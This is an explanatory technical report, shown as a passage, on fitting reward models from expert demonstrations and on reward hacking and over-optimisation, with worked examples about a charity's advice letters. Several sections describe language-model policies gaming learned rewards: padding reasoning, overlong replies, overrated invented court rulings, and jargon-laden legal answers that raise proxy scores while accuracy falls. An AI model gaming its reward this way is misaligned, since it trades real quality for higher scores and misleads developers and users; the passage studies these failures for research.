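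In principle η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it at 0.5, the value that worked best in a search. The discriminator classified nearly everything as failure when they set η low, and nearly everything as success when they set it high. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which applies the same loss to recorded experience, also fixes η at 0.5. A developer without a true measure of success would struggle to choose η by search.

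### Labelling rollouts by their answers

On some tasks, a program can check whether a rollout's final answer matches the expert's. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this check to label rollouts in their method, R-AIRL. The positives are the expert's reasoning traces and any rollouts whose final answer matches the expert's. The negatives are the remaining rollouts and corrupted copies of the expert's traces. Both classes contain text from both the expert and the policy, so authorship no longer predicts the label.

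For school mathematics problems, the corruptions flip the sign of an operation, alter a number slightly or swap the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and general science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Both kinds of corrupted trace keep much of the expert's format.

In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on the mathematics problems, accuracy was 31% without the agreement rule and 56% with it. Adding the corruptions hardly changed this accuracy, but it made the reward more useful for choosing among the policy's answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answer raised accuracy by 8 points with the agreement rule alone and by 18 points with all the corruptions. The correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 without the rule or the corruptions, 0.47 with the rule, and 0.54 with both. With all the corruptions, the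 correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

The agreement rule approximates a correctness check, because the expert's answers to these problems are nearly always right and a rollout that agrees with them is usually correct. Fanconi and colleagues also trained policies directly on a check of the final answer, and these did better than R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset. R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine, if we take the best of three ways of spacing the scores along the text. The learned reward is more useful for tasks the check can't do, such as ranking answers to new questions or finding the step where the reasoning went wrong.

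The labels are imperfect even on these tasks. A trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labelled positive, and a trace with a single slip at the end is labelled entirely negative. The charity's letters have a more basic problem, because two replies may both tell the tenant that a notice is invalid and still differ greatly in quality. Agreement on that point would therefore be a weak label.

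### Replacing the demonstrations with imitations

The positives can come from the model itself instead of the expert. Sun and van der Schaar first train the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then fit a reward that separates the replies it writes after SFT from those it wrote before. Both sets come from versions of the same model, so they share most of their phrasing, and the reward has less opportunity to learn to identify which version wrote a reply.

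They compared this with two rewards that used the demonstrations as positives, one with the untrained model's replies as negatives and the other with the SFT model's. They expected the second to be the most prone to exploitation, because SFT has already removed much of the difference in quality but left the difference in authorship. GAD starts from a similar position after its SFT warm-up, but it refits the reward during training.

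GPT-4 provided the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar tested harmlessness with GPT-2 and helpfulness with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used each of the three rewards for best-of-N selection among the SFT model's replies. Independent reward models gave the highest scores to replies selected with the reward fitted without demonstrations on either side. GPT-4 preferred these replies to ordinary ones from the SFT model 68% of the time for harmlessness and 93% of the time for helpfulness. Against replies selected with a reward trained on preference data, they won more often for harmlessness (42% to 23%) and less often for helpfulness (32% to 38%).

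The drawback is that this reward contains nothing that SFT failed to learn. If the adviser checks the dates in every tenancy agreement but the SFT model learns only the adviser's tone, the reward will favour the tone but not the checking. The ideal score is the log ratio of the SFT model's probability for a reply to the untrained model's, which the charity could calculate from the two models without training a reward. A separately trained reward is worth having only if it generalises better, as explicit rewards often do. As with DPO, training on the ideal score with β at 1 would only reproduce the SFT model, and a smaller β would exaggerate whatever changes SFT made, including any harmful ones.

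DITTO also trains on pairs in which both texts come from the model, and it prefers the one from the later checkpoint. This assumes that each round of training improves the model, which Shaikh and colleagues found was usually but not always true. Removing these pairs lowered the win rate only from 70.1% to 68.1%.

### Pre-training a reward to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, take the opposite approach to authorship and train on it deliberately. Their reward model, POLAR, scores a reply by comparing it with a reference reply to the same prompt. For pre-training, they collect text from a large and varied pool of language models. Each example has two replies from one model, A₁ and A₂, and one from another model, B₁. The loss is

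−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) )

which teaches the reward to give a higher score to a pair of replies from the same model. No one has to judge quality, so the data is cheap to produce in large amounts. Because the models on each side keep changing, the reward cannot succeed by learning the habits of one particular expert.

At this stage a high score means only that two replies seem to have the same source. Dou and colleagues therefore fine-tune the reward on human judgements. One model writes three replies to a prompt, so the reward can't use authorship to tell them apart, and a person ranks them. The best reply becomes the reference, and the reward learns to score the second-best above the worst. During policy training, POLAR compares each rollout with a reference reply, which could be the adviser's.

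With 7 billion parameters, POLAR agreed with human preferences in 85.5% of comparisons on creative writing, compared with 57.9% for the leading earlier reward models. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on POLAR's scores raised its average over 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Some of POLAR's lead may come from scoring replies against a reference, which conventional reward models don't have. POLAR also uses human rankings, so it does not meet the original aim of learning a reward without ratings, though Dou and colleagues report that it needs only a small set of them.

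| Choice | What it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current policy's rollouts | Penalising faults that the policy no longer has | The reward can swing between updates and forget old faults |
| A blend of current and recent rollouts | Forgotten faults and sudden swings | Some bias towards whatever separates the expert from older policies |
| Only the untrained model's rollouts | The expense and instability of refitting | No information about faults that appear during training |
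| Expert text paired with the wrong prompt | False negatives and clues to authorship | The reward may learn relevance and little else |
| Rollouts treated as unlabelled | Pressure to reject good rollouts | Someone must guess what share of them is good |
| Labels from agreement with the expert's answer, plus corrupted expert traces | False negatives and clues to authorship | The task needs an answer that a program can compare |
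| SFT samples in place of demonstrations | Learning who wrote the text | The reward misses whatever SFT failed to learn |
| Later checkpoints ranked above earlier ones | Overfitting to a handful of demonstrations | It assumes that every round improves the policy |
| Pre-training on telling policies apart | Poor generalisation from a small set of labels | Large-scale pre-training, some human rankings and a reference reply for every prompt |

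## Choosing what the reward model sees and how often it scores

Changing the training data is one way to stop a reward model from learning who wrote a reply. The charity can also restrict the model's input to remove some clues to authorship. The charity must then decide whether to score each reply once, at the end, or many times along the way.

### The provenance shortcut

A discriminator that reads everything can rely on any difference between the adviser's replies and the policy's, as it did with the case numbers. Length and formatting are often easier to detect than legal accuracy. The discriminator's score then depends on whether the adviser or the policy wrote the reply.

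A feature's effect on training depends on whether the policy can change it. A policy can change the length of its replies, so it learns to match the adviser's. If the reward model instead uses the lighting in camera images, which a robot can't change, to distinguish the robot's rollouts from the demonstrations, all the rollouts score badly whatever the robot does, and the reward can't guide training.

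In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used a version of GAIL to train a simulated robot arm from camera images. The arm learned to lift a red block and earned about 165 of a possible 200 points. When the researchers added two more blocks that the arm could ignore, its score fell to about 30. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of all 100 human demonstrations, and it classified any other arrangement as the policy's, even in 25 new human demonstrations. The policy did much better when its training episodes started from arrangements copied from the demonstrations.

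*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a general defence, which limits how much information reaches the discriminator. An encoder turns each input into a noisy code, and the discriminator receives only the code. The amount of information is measured as the average KL divergence between the code's distribution for a given input and a fixed Gaussian. A penalty, adjusted during training, holds this average at 0.5, which is less than the one bit needed to separate two equally common classes perfectly. The discriminator therefore can't become certain, and its scores keep distinguishing better rollouts from worse ones.

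A simulated humanoid trained this way on one motion-capture clip per skill performed a backflip with an average joint error of 0.36 radians. The error was 0.74 with GAIL and 0.26 with a hand-designed reward. When the demonstration was a video of a running figure, the policy learned to run when trained with the bottleneck but not with ordinary GAIL.

However, the bottleneck limits how much information the discriminator can use, not which information. In another of Żołna and colleagues' tests, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the policy's. Colour alone separates the two and takes little information to encode, so a restricted discriminator could still depend on it. Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation can make the problem worse when the irrelevant feature is the easier one to learn. Regularisation also cannot hide the positions of the extra blocks, because the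 discriminator has to be able to locate the red one.

They address this by showing the discriminator examples of what it should ignore. They take the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has hardly moved, from both the demonstrations and the rollouts. Only irrelevant features can separate these two sets. Whenever the discriminator classifies half or more of these frames correctly, training reverses its loss on them, so it unlearns the features it used to tell them apart. With the extra blocks present, this raised the score from about 30 to about 180, but it also relied on random cropping, rotation and recolouring of the images, without which the score was only about 10. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) proposes a penalty with a similar aim, which favours features that still identify the expert outside the training data.

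The charity could try the same remedy with the closing lines of letters, which contain no advice. The discriminator would then have to ignore the adviser's case numbers.

### Showing the reward model only chosen features

A stricter approach is to decide in advance which properties of a reply matter. A feature map, φ, turns each reply into a list of those properties, and the reward model receives only the list. Replies with the same features get the same score, and the best score is the log density ratio of the features instead of that of the replies.

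In the three-reply example, suppose the only feature is whether a reply states the law correctly, as A and B do and C does not. The adviser gets the law right 90% of the time and the starting policy 50%. A and B therefore both score log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and C scores log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. The adviser sends B less often, but that no longer lowers B's score. With β at 1, the best policy for this reward sends A 36% of the time, B 54% and C 10%. This policy gets the law right as often as the adviser does, without copying the adviser's preference for A.

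PARED, the method of Wiliński and colleagues, takes this approach. Its eight features are the reply's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, its length, and the shares of it devoted to five topics that a statistical model found in the data. The reward is log D from a logistic model that combines the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products, and a developer can read all 44 weights.

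Like any logistic classifier on features, this one has nothing to learn once the averages match. To see why, let u be the list of 44 terms and w their weights. When all the weights are zero, every reply gets a D of 0.5, and the slope of the classifier's objective with respect to w is

½ · ( E_expert[u] − E_policy[u] )

If the averages match, the slope is zero. The objective is concave (it has a single peak), so no other weights can do better and the reward is the same for every reply. The classifier can therefore detect only differences in these averages. Because the averages include squares and products, matching them also matches how widely each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

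A policy can pass this test with replies very different from the adviser's. Suppose the adviser writes 200 words to half the tenants and 400 to the other half, while the policy writes 300 words three-quarters of the time, and 100 or 500 words one-eighth of the time each. Both average 300 words with the same variance, so average length and average squared length cannot distinguish them, even though the adviser and the policy never write replies of the same length. The averages are also taken over all letters together, so a policy could send its long replies to simple questions and its short ones to complicated questions, and only the helpfulness rating might reveal it.

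To check how much the demonstrations contributed, Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies using only the average of the two ratings as the reward. The figures are win rates against each original model.

| Model and starting point | Ratings only | PARED |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, without SFT | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen, after SFT | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma, without SFT | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemma, after SFT | 75.9% | 61.8% |

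Fitting the reward to demonstrations clearly helped only for Qwen after SFT. For Gemma, maximising the ratings directly worked better. Even in Qwen's successful run, the measured overall distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations grew during training, from 0.0075 to 0.0236, so closer matching does not explain the gain.

Adding a feature can also hurt performance. For Qwen without SFT, PARED's win rate was 72.1% with length as a feature and 84.6% without it, though Wiliński and colleagues judged the two sets of runs separately. When they froze the reward, one policy also exploited length.

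Damani and colleagues tested the choice of features more directly in VARL, which combines a discriminator's score with a check on the output. For story writing, one discriminator received the full stories, relied on their length, and made the length of the policy's stories swing up and down. Another received short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by a separate language model. With the descriptions, training was more stable and the policy's stories did better with the judge model that served as the check. Only the discriminator's input differed between the two runs, so it probably caused the improvement, but Damani and colleagues compared them on only one task.

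A reward model can fail to learn a property even when its input contains all the necessary information. In VARL's bug-fixing experiment, the feature map removes only the model's reasoning. The human programmers' fixes came without reasoning, so leaving it in would have let the discriminator identify the policy's fixes immediately. The discriminator still received the whole program, but a policy trained on its score alone learned to make small, human-like edits without fixing more bugs. Damani and colleagues suggest this is because the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, while correctness is only implicit.

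### Matching features without a discriminator

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, remove the discriminator altogether. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, takes its features from a frozen copy of the starting model. As the copy reads a text, it produces internal activations, and φ(y) is a long list of these from three depths of the network. For each prompt, the method reduces the squared distance between the average features of the policy's rollouts and the features of the expert's text. With n rollouts, the reward for rollout j is

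r_j = 2 · φ(y_j)·φ(y_E) − (2/(n − 1)) · Σ_{k≠j} φ(y_j)·φ(y_k)

The first term is high when the rollout's features resemble the expert's. The second lowers the reward when those features resemble the other rollouts', which discourages the policy from always writing the same thing. Suppose each of the three replies in the example has its own feature. A reply's average reward is then 2 × (the adviser's probability − the policy's probability), which is 1.0 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.8 for C. These values are twice those in the first expert-minus-policy update.

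Like GAIL's reward, this one adapts to the policy, even though the features never change. It has no discriminator weights to fit, so it cannot memorise the demonstrations. Unlike PARED, the method compares features separately for each prompt.

Jelassi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming questions and tested it on several programming benchmarks. With their method, the model solved 54.8% of the problems in a single deterministic attempt, compared with 48.3% after SFT and 53.5% after reinforcement learning on whether the code passed its tests. When they trained on raw code, which has no tests, their method reached 54.8% and SFT reached 50.4%. The training rollouts continued the expert's own text for only eight tokens, so they are very different from the charity's full letters. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters.

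It is also hard to say what these activations represent, whereas a developer can inspect PARED's features by name. Replacing the frozen network's trained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and a larger network gave no improvement. Rescaling the activations so that a few could not dominate the distance mattered more.

Whatever feature map is used, the reward can't teach or preserve behaviour that the features don't capture. Suppose reply B leaves out a deadline that A mentions. A reward based only on whether the law is right doesn't reflect the omission, and the policy sends the worse reply 54% of the time, compared with the adviser's 20%. The policy may also lose good habits. If it used to check the dates in tenancy agreements, it may stop when replies without the check score slightly better on the chosen features, and only the KL penalty would counteract this. With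 Żołna and colleagues' remedy, the discriminator still receives the full input, so it can learn unforeseen aspects of quality, but it can also learn any shortcut that doesn't appear in the frames it was trained to ignore.

### One score per reply, or many

Fanconi and colleagues tested how often a reward model should score in R-AIRL, which labels solutions mainly by whether their answers match the expert's. Their reward model can score any token, based on the text up to that point. Sparse scoring covers only the last token, interval scoring every fifteenth, and dense scoring every token. Each score also applies to the unscored tokens before it. They average the scores over the whole solution, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage.

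The table shows the percentage of questions that the trained policies answered correctly. The mathematics problems are school exercises from GSM8K, the general questions come from MMLU-Pro, and the medical questions come from MedReason.

| Questions | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Mathematics | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
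| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| General | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| General | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| General | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 |
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Medical | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| Medical | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 |

Sparse scoring was the best of the three in seven of the nine settings. It also beat SFT in seven, compared with six for interval scoring and four for dense. The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each figure, so the differences on medical questions could be due to chance. For dense scoring with Qwen2.5-7B on those questions, Fanconi and colleagues' appendix gives 67.6 instead of 66.5, which would put dense first there. Dense scoring did severe damage with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, but with Qwen3-4B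 it came within a point of sparse on all three sets.

Dense scores could in principle show the policy which steps to change. R-AIRL loses this advantage because it averages the scores into one number per solution, but the errors in the scores still affect that average. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability to these errors. They say that training on every token amplifies the reward model's misclassifications and makes the policy's reward noisier.

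The labels make such errors likely. If a 200-token solution goes wrong at token 150, dense training labels all 200 tokens as negative, including the 149 correct ones. The reward model scores early tokens from the opening alone, which may be the same in right and wrong solutions, so any difference it learns there may be one of style. These early scores make up much of the average. Sparse scoring gives a single score based on the whole solution.

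The dense reward still contained useful information, even though it had trained the Qwen2.5-7B policy badly. When Fanconi and colleagues used it to choose the best of 16 solutions from that policy, accuracy on mathematics rose from 38.4% to 55.7%.

Dense scores also helped locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct mathematics solutions, changed one operator or number in each, and looked for the largest drop in score between neighbouring tokens. With dense scoring, this drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. Interval scoring located the right region in 66% to 86% of cases, but the regions were so wide that chance alone would give 52% to 56%.

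The same scores can work for finding mistakes and fail in training because finding a mistake depends only on the difference between neighbouring scores. If the reward model scores a whole passage too low because of its style, the error largely cancels when we subtract one token's score from the next. In training, the same error lowers the average for the whole solution. The test was favourable, though, because the reward model had trained on solutions corrupted in similar ways. Fanconi and colleagues give only individual examples for mistakes that the policy made itself.

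Scoring a solution in pieces can also encourage padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a strong length bias in reward models that score each step of reasoning. It also describes policies that produce repetitive thoughts and useless self-corrections when they are rewarded for accurate, consistent reasoning. R-AIRL averages the scores, so a solution gains nothing just from having more of them to add up, but padding can still raise the average. If 150 tokens score 1 each and 50 tokens containing a mistake score −2 each, the average is 0.25. Adding 200 tokens that restate the correct steps, each scoring 1, raises the average to 0.63 without fixing the mistake.

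## Why training hard against a well-fitted reward can make results worse

Padding earns a higher reward when the reward model scores some passages wrongly, but correcting all those errors would not make the reward safe to maximise. If the charity fits a reward once and freezes it, training can push the policy beyond matching the adviser, even when the reward is exactly the density ratio the theory calls for.

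### Overshooting with a perfect reward

Take again the letter with two possible replies, where the adviser sends A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the starting policy π₀ does the reverse. The exact log ratio is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for A and −1.39 for B. The charity freezes this reward and trains the policy on it, with a KL penalty for leaving π₀. Putting the log ratio into the exact solution gives the same form as for DPO,

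π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( p(y)/π₀(y) )^(1/β)

where p is the adviser's distribution. When β is 1, π₀ cancels and the policy equals the adviser: the weights are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for A and 0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 for B. When β is 0.5, the ratios are squared. The weights become 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 and 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05, and dividing by their sum gives 98.5% and 1.5%.

| | Share of A | Average learned reward | KL(policy ‖ expert) |
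|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | −0.83 | 0.83 |
| β = 2 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| β = 1 | 80% | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 1.34 | 0.16 |
| β = 0.1 | Almost 100% | 1.39 | 0.22 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, but the policy is closest to the adviser in the middle. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy's gain in average reward is exactly β times the sum of two KL divergences, one from the new policy to the old and one from the old to the new. Here the gain is 1.66 at β = 1 and 2.18 at β = 0.5, so about a quarter of the 2.18 comes after the policy has passed the adviser.

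Overshooting does no harm if A is the better reply, but it does when the adviser's habit is good only in moderation. Suppose the adviser's replies average 400 words and the starting policy's average 300, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50. The log ratio then rises by 0.04 with every extra word, without limit. A 700-word reply is unlikely to come from the adviser, but it is far less likely to come from the starting policy. Under the exact solution, replies average 300 + 100/β words, which is 400 at β = 1, 500 at β = 0.5 and 1,300 at β = 0.1. Chi and colleagues' student began writing excessively long replies when they froze its discriminator, as this calculation would predict, although errors in the discriminator could have had the same effect.

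### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) and J_learned(π) be a policy's average true and learned reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains a π and a π′ for which

J_learned(π) < J_learned(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the learned reward and lowers the true one. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the learned reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way, so the pair of rewards is hackable. If the learned reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

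The second reward is safe only because this robot never acts at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all randomised policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically. In the three-reply example, the fitted reward was 1.51 for A, −0.15 for B and −1.36 for C. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is bad, so the reward never places a worse reply above a better one. A policy that chooses between A and C with equal probability averages 0.08, which is higher than the −0.15 for always sending B, even though it gives bad advice half the time.

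Almost every learned reward is hackable by this standard, which Skalse and colleagues concede is arguably too strict. It covers anything that could happen, whether or not training produces it. In the three-reply example, the exact solution moves probability up the ranking at every β, so bad advice only becomes rarer. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, instead defines hacking by the outcome of training. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on what a base policy does. In the formal version given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), hacking occurs when the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Over-optimisation starts earlier, when further training begins to lower true quality.

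### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a reply to a letter is worth 0 if it invents a court ruling and 0.5 otherwise. The starting policy invents a ruling once in 10,000 replies. The learned reward gives those replies a score of 1 and scores all others correctly. Its mean squared error on the starting policy's replies is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 of those replies would miss the fault about 90% of the time.

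Best-of-N selection selects an invented ruling whenever one appears among the candidates, which happens in 0.2% of cases with 16 candidates and in 63% with 10,000. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Under its exact solution, 1.5% of replies contain an invented ruling when β is 0.1, and 69% do when β is 0.05. The reward model's error on the original replies is the same throughout, but optimisation shifts the policy towards replies that the reward overrates.

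Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into general bounds. They measure regret, the amount of true reward by which a method falls short of some good comparison policy. Let ε² be the reward's mean squared error on the starting policy's replies. Let C, the coverage, be the average over the comparison policy's replies of how many times likelier that policy is to write them than the starting policy. If the comparison policy is the adviser in the two-reply example, C is 3.25. It is much larger when good replies are rare at the start. Whatever method the charity uses, there are cases in which its regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). For best-of-N, regret is at most a constant times

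R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

once N is large enough compared with C, where R is the range of the reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good reply. The second rises, because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With ε² at 0.0001, the second term is 0.04 for 16 candidates and 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that the rising term is real, in that some problems make best-of-N do this badly.

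Some reward errors are harmless, such as overrating every reply to one letter by the same amount. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds regret using only the error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average error. The bound still relies on the data covering the replies that matter.

A learned reward can predict most held-out preferences correctly and still make results worse when a planner searches hard against it. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) started from policies cloned from the labelled data and fitted a reward to people's preferences between clips of behaviour. At each step, a planner simulated 256 variations on the cloned policy's plan and executed an average of them, weighted towards those with high scores. They made the search harder by adjusting a "temperature" so that the weights favoured the top plans more strongly.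 In the simulator, a two-legged running robot's true return fell from 480 to 262 as the search became harder. With the true reward in place of the learned one, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980, so the learned reward was responsible for the drop. On a drawer-opening task, the cloned policy succeeded in all 10 runs, but hard search on a reward fitted to 300 human-labelled pairs failed in all 20. Across the study, the learned rewards still ordered 75% to 97% of held-out pairs correctly.

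Using 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500 stopped hard search from lowering the return on the drawer task, but on a plate-sliding task, hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319.

Bakshi and Bose prove a simple rule for when the damage begins. For a policy of the exact-solution form, the true reward changes with 1/β at a rate equal to

Cov( true reward, learned reward )

calculated over the outputs that the policy currently favours. Pressing harder helps for as long as this covariance is positive. Held-out accuracy measures agreement on the labelled data, where it can stay high after the covariance among the policy's own favourites has turned negative.

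### When a KL penalty fails

Developers use the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on how often the reward is very wrong. The paper treats the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

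Suppose the chance that the learned reward overrates a reply by more than t is 1/t². A policy could copy the starting policy in 99% of its replies and write something overrated by at least 1,000 in the rest, which raises the average learned reward by about 10. The starting policy wrote such replies with a probability of one in a million, so the KL divergence is roughly 0.01 × log(10,000) − 0.01, or 0.08. Writing something overrated by a million in one reply out of 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL of about 0.00015. The learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL shrinks towards zero and nearly every reply stays the same, so true quality is no better than before training. If the errors are instead light-tailed, with a chance of e^(−t) of exceeding t, each of these two policies has a KL of about 10, and the KL penalty discourages them.

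Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the best policy's quality rises without limit as β falls. They doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. For instance, when a reward overrates long replies, its error and the true quality both depend on the reply's text.

Heavy tails may not be the main problem in current models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But a policy can exploit a reward without heavy tails, as it did with the invented court rulings, which scored 1 when they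 should have scored 0.

### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers have measured the decline mostly with rewards fitted to preferences rather than to expert-versus-policy labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the method in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained and tested smaller proxy models on these pairs, then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

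Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

with a and b fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000. The table works through both curves with illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-N, and a = 1 and b = 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The third column comes from their formula for the KL of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N.

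| d | KL | N needed | Quality, best-of-N | Quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 10^16 | −3.00 | 0.62 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N, which is 2 here, and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning, which is 2.7. The proxy's score keeps growing roughly in proportion to d, so it doesn't show where the true reward peaks.

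Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent normal noise with the same variance, the true score rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to replies unlike those the proxy trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

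In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty only made the policy stop sooner, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also estimate the gain from collecting new labels and refitting the proxy k times during training. If a and b stay the same, quality rises by b·d·log k. Four rounds would then raise the reinforcement-learning figure at d = 4 from 1.23 to 4.00, which is probably too optimistic because a and b are unlikely to stay the same.

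### The same decline without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to optimise against, but its results decline anyway. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates first rose with KL and then fell. Under the weaker penalties, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

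Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model's win rate declined soonest. Win rates declined least with IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two replies instead of an ever larger one. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward picked the preferred summary had no clear relationship with the win rate. This is consistent with the weakness seen in SPIN, whose loss can improve while probability moves to replies that appear in none of the pairs.

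### Measurements and limits from 2026

In newer experiments, quality sometimes plateaus and sometimes collapses. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies with a KL weight of 0.005 and measured quality with two larger reward models. After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the gain in the learned reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this plateau to the KL penalty.

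Average performance can stay flat while performance on some prompts collapses. On a separate set of factual questions, Llama policies trained against a Llama reward model fell from 35% correct to 2%. They had learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

The failure in *Better Call Reward* (2026) was quicker. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward of a language model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL stayed below 0.01 throughout. Of 320 examples, the model got 141 wrong after training that it had got right before, and 4 right that it had got wrong. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A low KL therefore does not guarantee safety. Gao and colleagues had already noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially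 with only a small increase in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the gain in quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of quality among replies, and p the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about replies outside them, so any gain has to come from picking the best of the replies that they cover. The best of many normally distributed draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A KL budget much above log(pM) therefore adds risk without adding quality.

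Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to test how peak quality depends on the amount of data, M, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. A straight line in √log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. Increasing M 500-fold raises √log M by only 40%. They ran the tests with best-of-N and a reweighting of the starting policy's replies, and have not yet repeated them with trained policies or human preferences.

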